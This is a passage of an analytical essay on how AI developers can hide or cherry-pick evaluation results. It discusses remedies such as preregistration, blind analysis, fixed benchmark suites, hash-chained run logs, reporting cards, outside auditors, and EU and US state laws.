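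The difference is far too large to be chance. If selective publication explained all of it, and every positive result was published, journals would publish only about one negative result in 30. Andrews and Kasy's estimate from replications in economics and psychology was similar. But selective publication probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Researchers may choose the registered format for riskier ideas or for replications of doubtful findings, which would lower the share of positive results even without any selection. In standard papers, some researchers may also have turned negative results into positive ones by trying several analyses.

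*Frontier Lag* is itself preregistered. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that negative papers would test older models, and they reported that the prediction failed. They also list their departures from the plan, as Gringras did in his study of scaffolds. They changed the language model that read the papers and left out two planned variables and one planned test. The plan also required them to stop and revise their coding rules if the two human coders agreed too little about which model a paper had tested. A miscalculation made the agreement look sufficient, so they continued without revising the rules.

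Preregistration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of people, but a developer can run a benchmark privately in an afternoon and register a plan after seeing the score. To prevent this, someone else would have to withhold the questions from the developer until it has filed its plan. A developer could also file a vague plan, or file several and mention only the one that gave the result it wanted.

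A public register would show which planned evaluations have no published result, but not what the results were. It also wouldn't reveal evaluations that developers never registered. Little is registered at present. Reuel and colleagues' database of 635 benchmarks had a field for a preregistration link, which was filled in for none of them.

### Blind analysis

Blind analysis hides the result until the analysts have fixed their method, so they cannot check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Jeng describes its use in a search for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of an electron's charge. William Fairbank's group measured the charge on small niobium spheres and obtained −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, in units of the electron's charge. These were close to the −1/3, 0 and +1/3 that the theory required, but other groups found no free quarks. The calculations were complicated,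 and some suspected that the group's expectations had influenced them. The group therefore added a secret random number to the raw data and removed it only after completing the calculations. The resulting charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted neither the quark theory nor any other major theory.

An AI developer could similarly hide the score from its engineers while they check its test software. A colleague could add a secret number of points, so that engineers who saw 67.5% couldn't tell whether the true score was above or below the forecast of 72%. But engineers look for faults by reading individual answers, and anyone who reads enough of them can estimate the score. To prevent this, the engineers could receive equal numbers of answers marked right and wrong, from several models with the names removed. They would then be as likely to find a wrong answer that the software had accepted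 as a right answer that it had rejected.

Blinding can't reveal an unreported result. A developer can analyse five evaluations blind, uncover all five scores and publish only the best. It can also break the blind early without outsiders being able to tell. Blinding mainly helps people who want to protect their analysis from their own expectations.

### A fixed suite and a complete log

The simplest defence against missing benchmarks is to have an outside body fix a set of benchmarks and settings, and have every developer report all of them for every release. Any omission is then visible, and nobody has to guess whether the developer had meant to run the test.

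Omitting results can make a model look considerably better. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival on 12 benchmarks and the measured leads differ only by chance. If the developer drops the four worst results, the remaining eight will show an average lead of about half the standard error of a single benchmark. That is 1.8 times the standard error of the average over all 12, so the lead would look almost statistically significant.

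With a fixed suite, a developer can still test 27 variants on all 12 benchmarks and release the luckiest variant's scores. The suite also gives developers a clear target for training, and it goes out of date. Its maintainer has to retire saturated or faulty benchmarks for all companies at once, without letting any one company influence the timing.

To expose hidden runs, an outsider needs a log that the developer can't edit afterwards. Cryptographers solve this with a *hash function* H, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can in practice find a second file that gives the same one. A developer can therefore commit to a record by publishing

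c = H(r, record)

where r is a long random number that it keeps secret for now. When it later reveals the record and r, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the record hasn't changed. The random number is necessary because a test with 200 questions has only 201 possible scores. Without it, an outsider could hash every possible score and see which one matched.

To commit to a whole series of runs, the developer links each entry to the one before:

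hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ, recordₜ)

Deleting or changing the third run would alter every later value of h. If the developer publishes each value as it goes along, outsiders can count the runs immediately and check their contents later. They no longer have to assume a number of attempts, as Yang and Chen do in their analysis of leaderboards. If the developer publishes the best of eight runs and later opens the whole log, readers can average all eight.

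Commitments can also show that a forecast came before its result, but only if the developer must reveal all of them. Otherwise it could commit to ten different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

The main weakness is that a chain provides no evidence about runs that were never entered in it. A developer could test a model on an unrecorded machine and then log a single official run. To prevent this, someone outside the company must control something that every run needs. For example, a benchmark's maintainer could keep the answers private and do all the scoring, so that every attempt is recorded externally. These records would resemble the drug regulator's files, which list trials whether or not the company publishes them. The developer could still practice on similar questions of its own, but if it took the real test several times and reported only its luckiest score, the other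 attempts would be on record.

A complete log with an outside check is the only technical measure here that would reveal both that an unreported result exists and what its value is.

### Reporting templates

Several groups have proposed standard forms for reporting evaluations. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results that lists each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. Safety tests and outside risk assessments have separate sections, so readers can quickly see which sections are empty.

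Readers can't tell why a section is empty, though. In the sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, every field for safety tests and third-party assessment reads "N.A." That could mean nobody ran such a test, or someone ran one and didn't publish the result. Dhar and colleagues also say that reports shouldn't require evaluations that need undue computing power. This is reasonable, since small developers can't afford to run every evaluation, but it gives any developer an acceptable reason for a gap.

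The form would be more useful if, instead of entering "N.A", developers had to choose between "not run", "run but not published" and "not applicable". A developer that wanted to hide a bad result would then have to make a false statement that a colleague, a leaked document or a court could later prove false, a risk it avoids by leaving a field blank.

Software largely fills in the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues from existing sources, so the cards don't depend on developers' willingness to complete a form. They trace each reported score to its details. A claim about GPT-5's score on "MATH", for example, is linked to a specific 500-question version, the subset of questions used and the metric. This exposes a developer that switches to an easier subset while keeping the benchmark's name. But the software can only collect what someone has published. The median benchmark had 10.7% of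 the desired documentation, and the cards don't grade or penalize missing documentation.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus more on the people behind an evaluation. Their form records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They note that companies in AI and other industries have strong incentives to game audits and influence how others report them.

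One study scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they covered each subject, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. Coverage of what the evaluators had tested averaged 1.25, access and resources averaged 0.35, and how evaluators were chosen and paid averaged 0.15. Only three reports included anything on that last subject, all minimally, so readers of the other 17 couldn't tell whether an evaluator's next contract depended on the developer's goodwill.

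The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that discloses that it had no outside review can get full marks for that item. Staufer and colleagues chose the reports themselves, and companies may have become more open since. None of the three forms would reveal a result that its owner was prepared to hide, but they do make it harder to leave something out without anyone noticing.

### Outside auditors

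An auditor inside the company could look at the log directly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. They propose audits based on confidential access to a company's records, staff and systems, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think the upper two levels are feasible yet.

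Auditors have an incentive to reach conclusions that companies like, because a company that dislikes one auditor's report can hire another next time. The company can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. If each auditor independently has an even chance of reaching a favourable conclusion, a company that hires three and publishes only one report can publish a favourable one 87.5% of the time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of all financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also recommend payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

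Time and access can limit an auditor as much as money does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator in that position can run its own tests but has little time to investigate the company's.

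Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Information matters most for finding unreported results. An evaluator who sees the company's internal evaluation results can compare them with the system card, but one who can only send questions to the model learns nothing about earlier runs, however long the test lasts. Lasting access to the same version of a model also helps, because it lets outsiders repeat a published run after the developer has moved on to a newer version.

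An auditor may also need the company's permission to publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but an auditor in a weaker position might leave something out to avoid a dispute. When a company must approve publication, an auditor who sees everything can correct the company's understanding of its own results, but the public can't count on learning of those corrections.

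### What companies have promised and what the law requires

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle see results that the company never published. Whether the public would learn of those results depends on whether the evaluators can read complete logs and publish without approval. The pledges are also voluntary, and developers have often weakened earlier commitments of this kind when revising their safety frameworks.

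The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations, including adversarial testing, for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act also lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. A demand for internal test records could reveal an unreported result to the Commission, though confidentiality rules may keep it from the public. If the Commission only tested the model again, it would learn how capable the model is but not what the developer had found earlier.

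The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues note, doesn't say what that means in practice. A developer could take it to mean letting evaluators question the model for a few days, which wouldn't expose any earlier runs.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have to register from November 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A disappointing benchmark score isn't an incident, and neither is a worrying result on a test of dangerous capabilities if nothing has gone wrong, so the reporting duty wouldn't normally cover either.

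California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers still have plenty of room to choose what the summaries include. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could expose a hidden safety result but is unlikely to expose a hidden coding score. A California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would help outsiders find out who had examined a company, and it might discourage auditors from helping to hide results, but it would not list the evaluations a developer had run.
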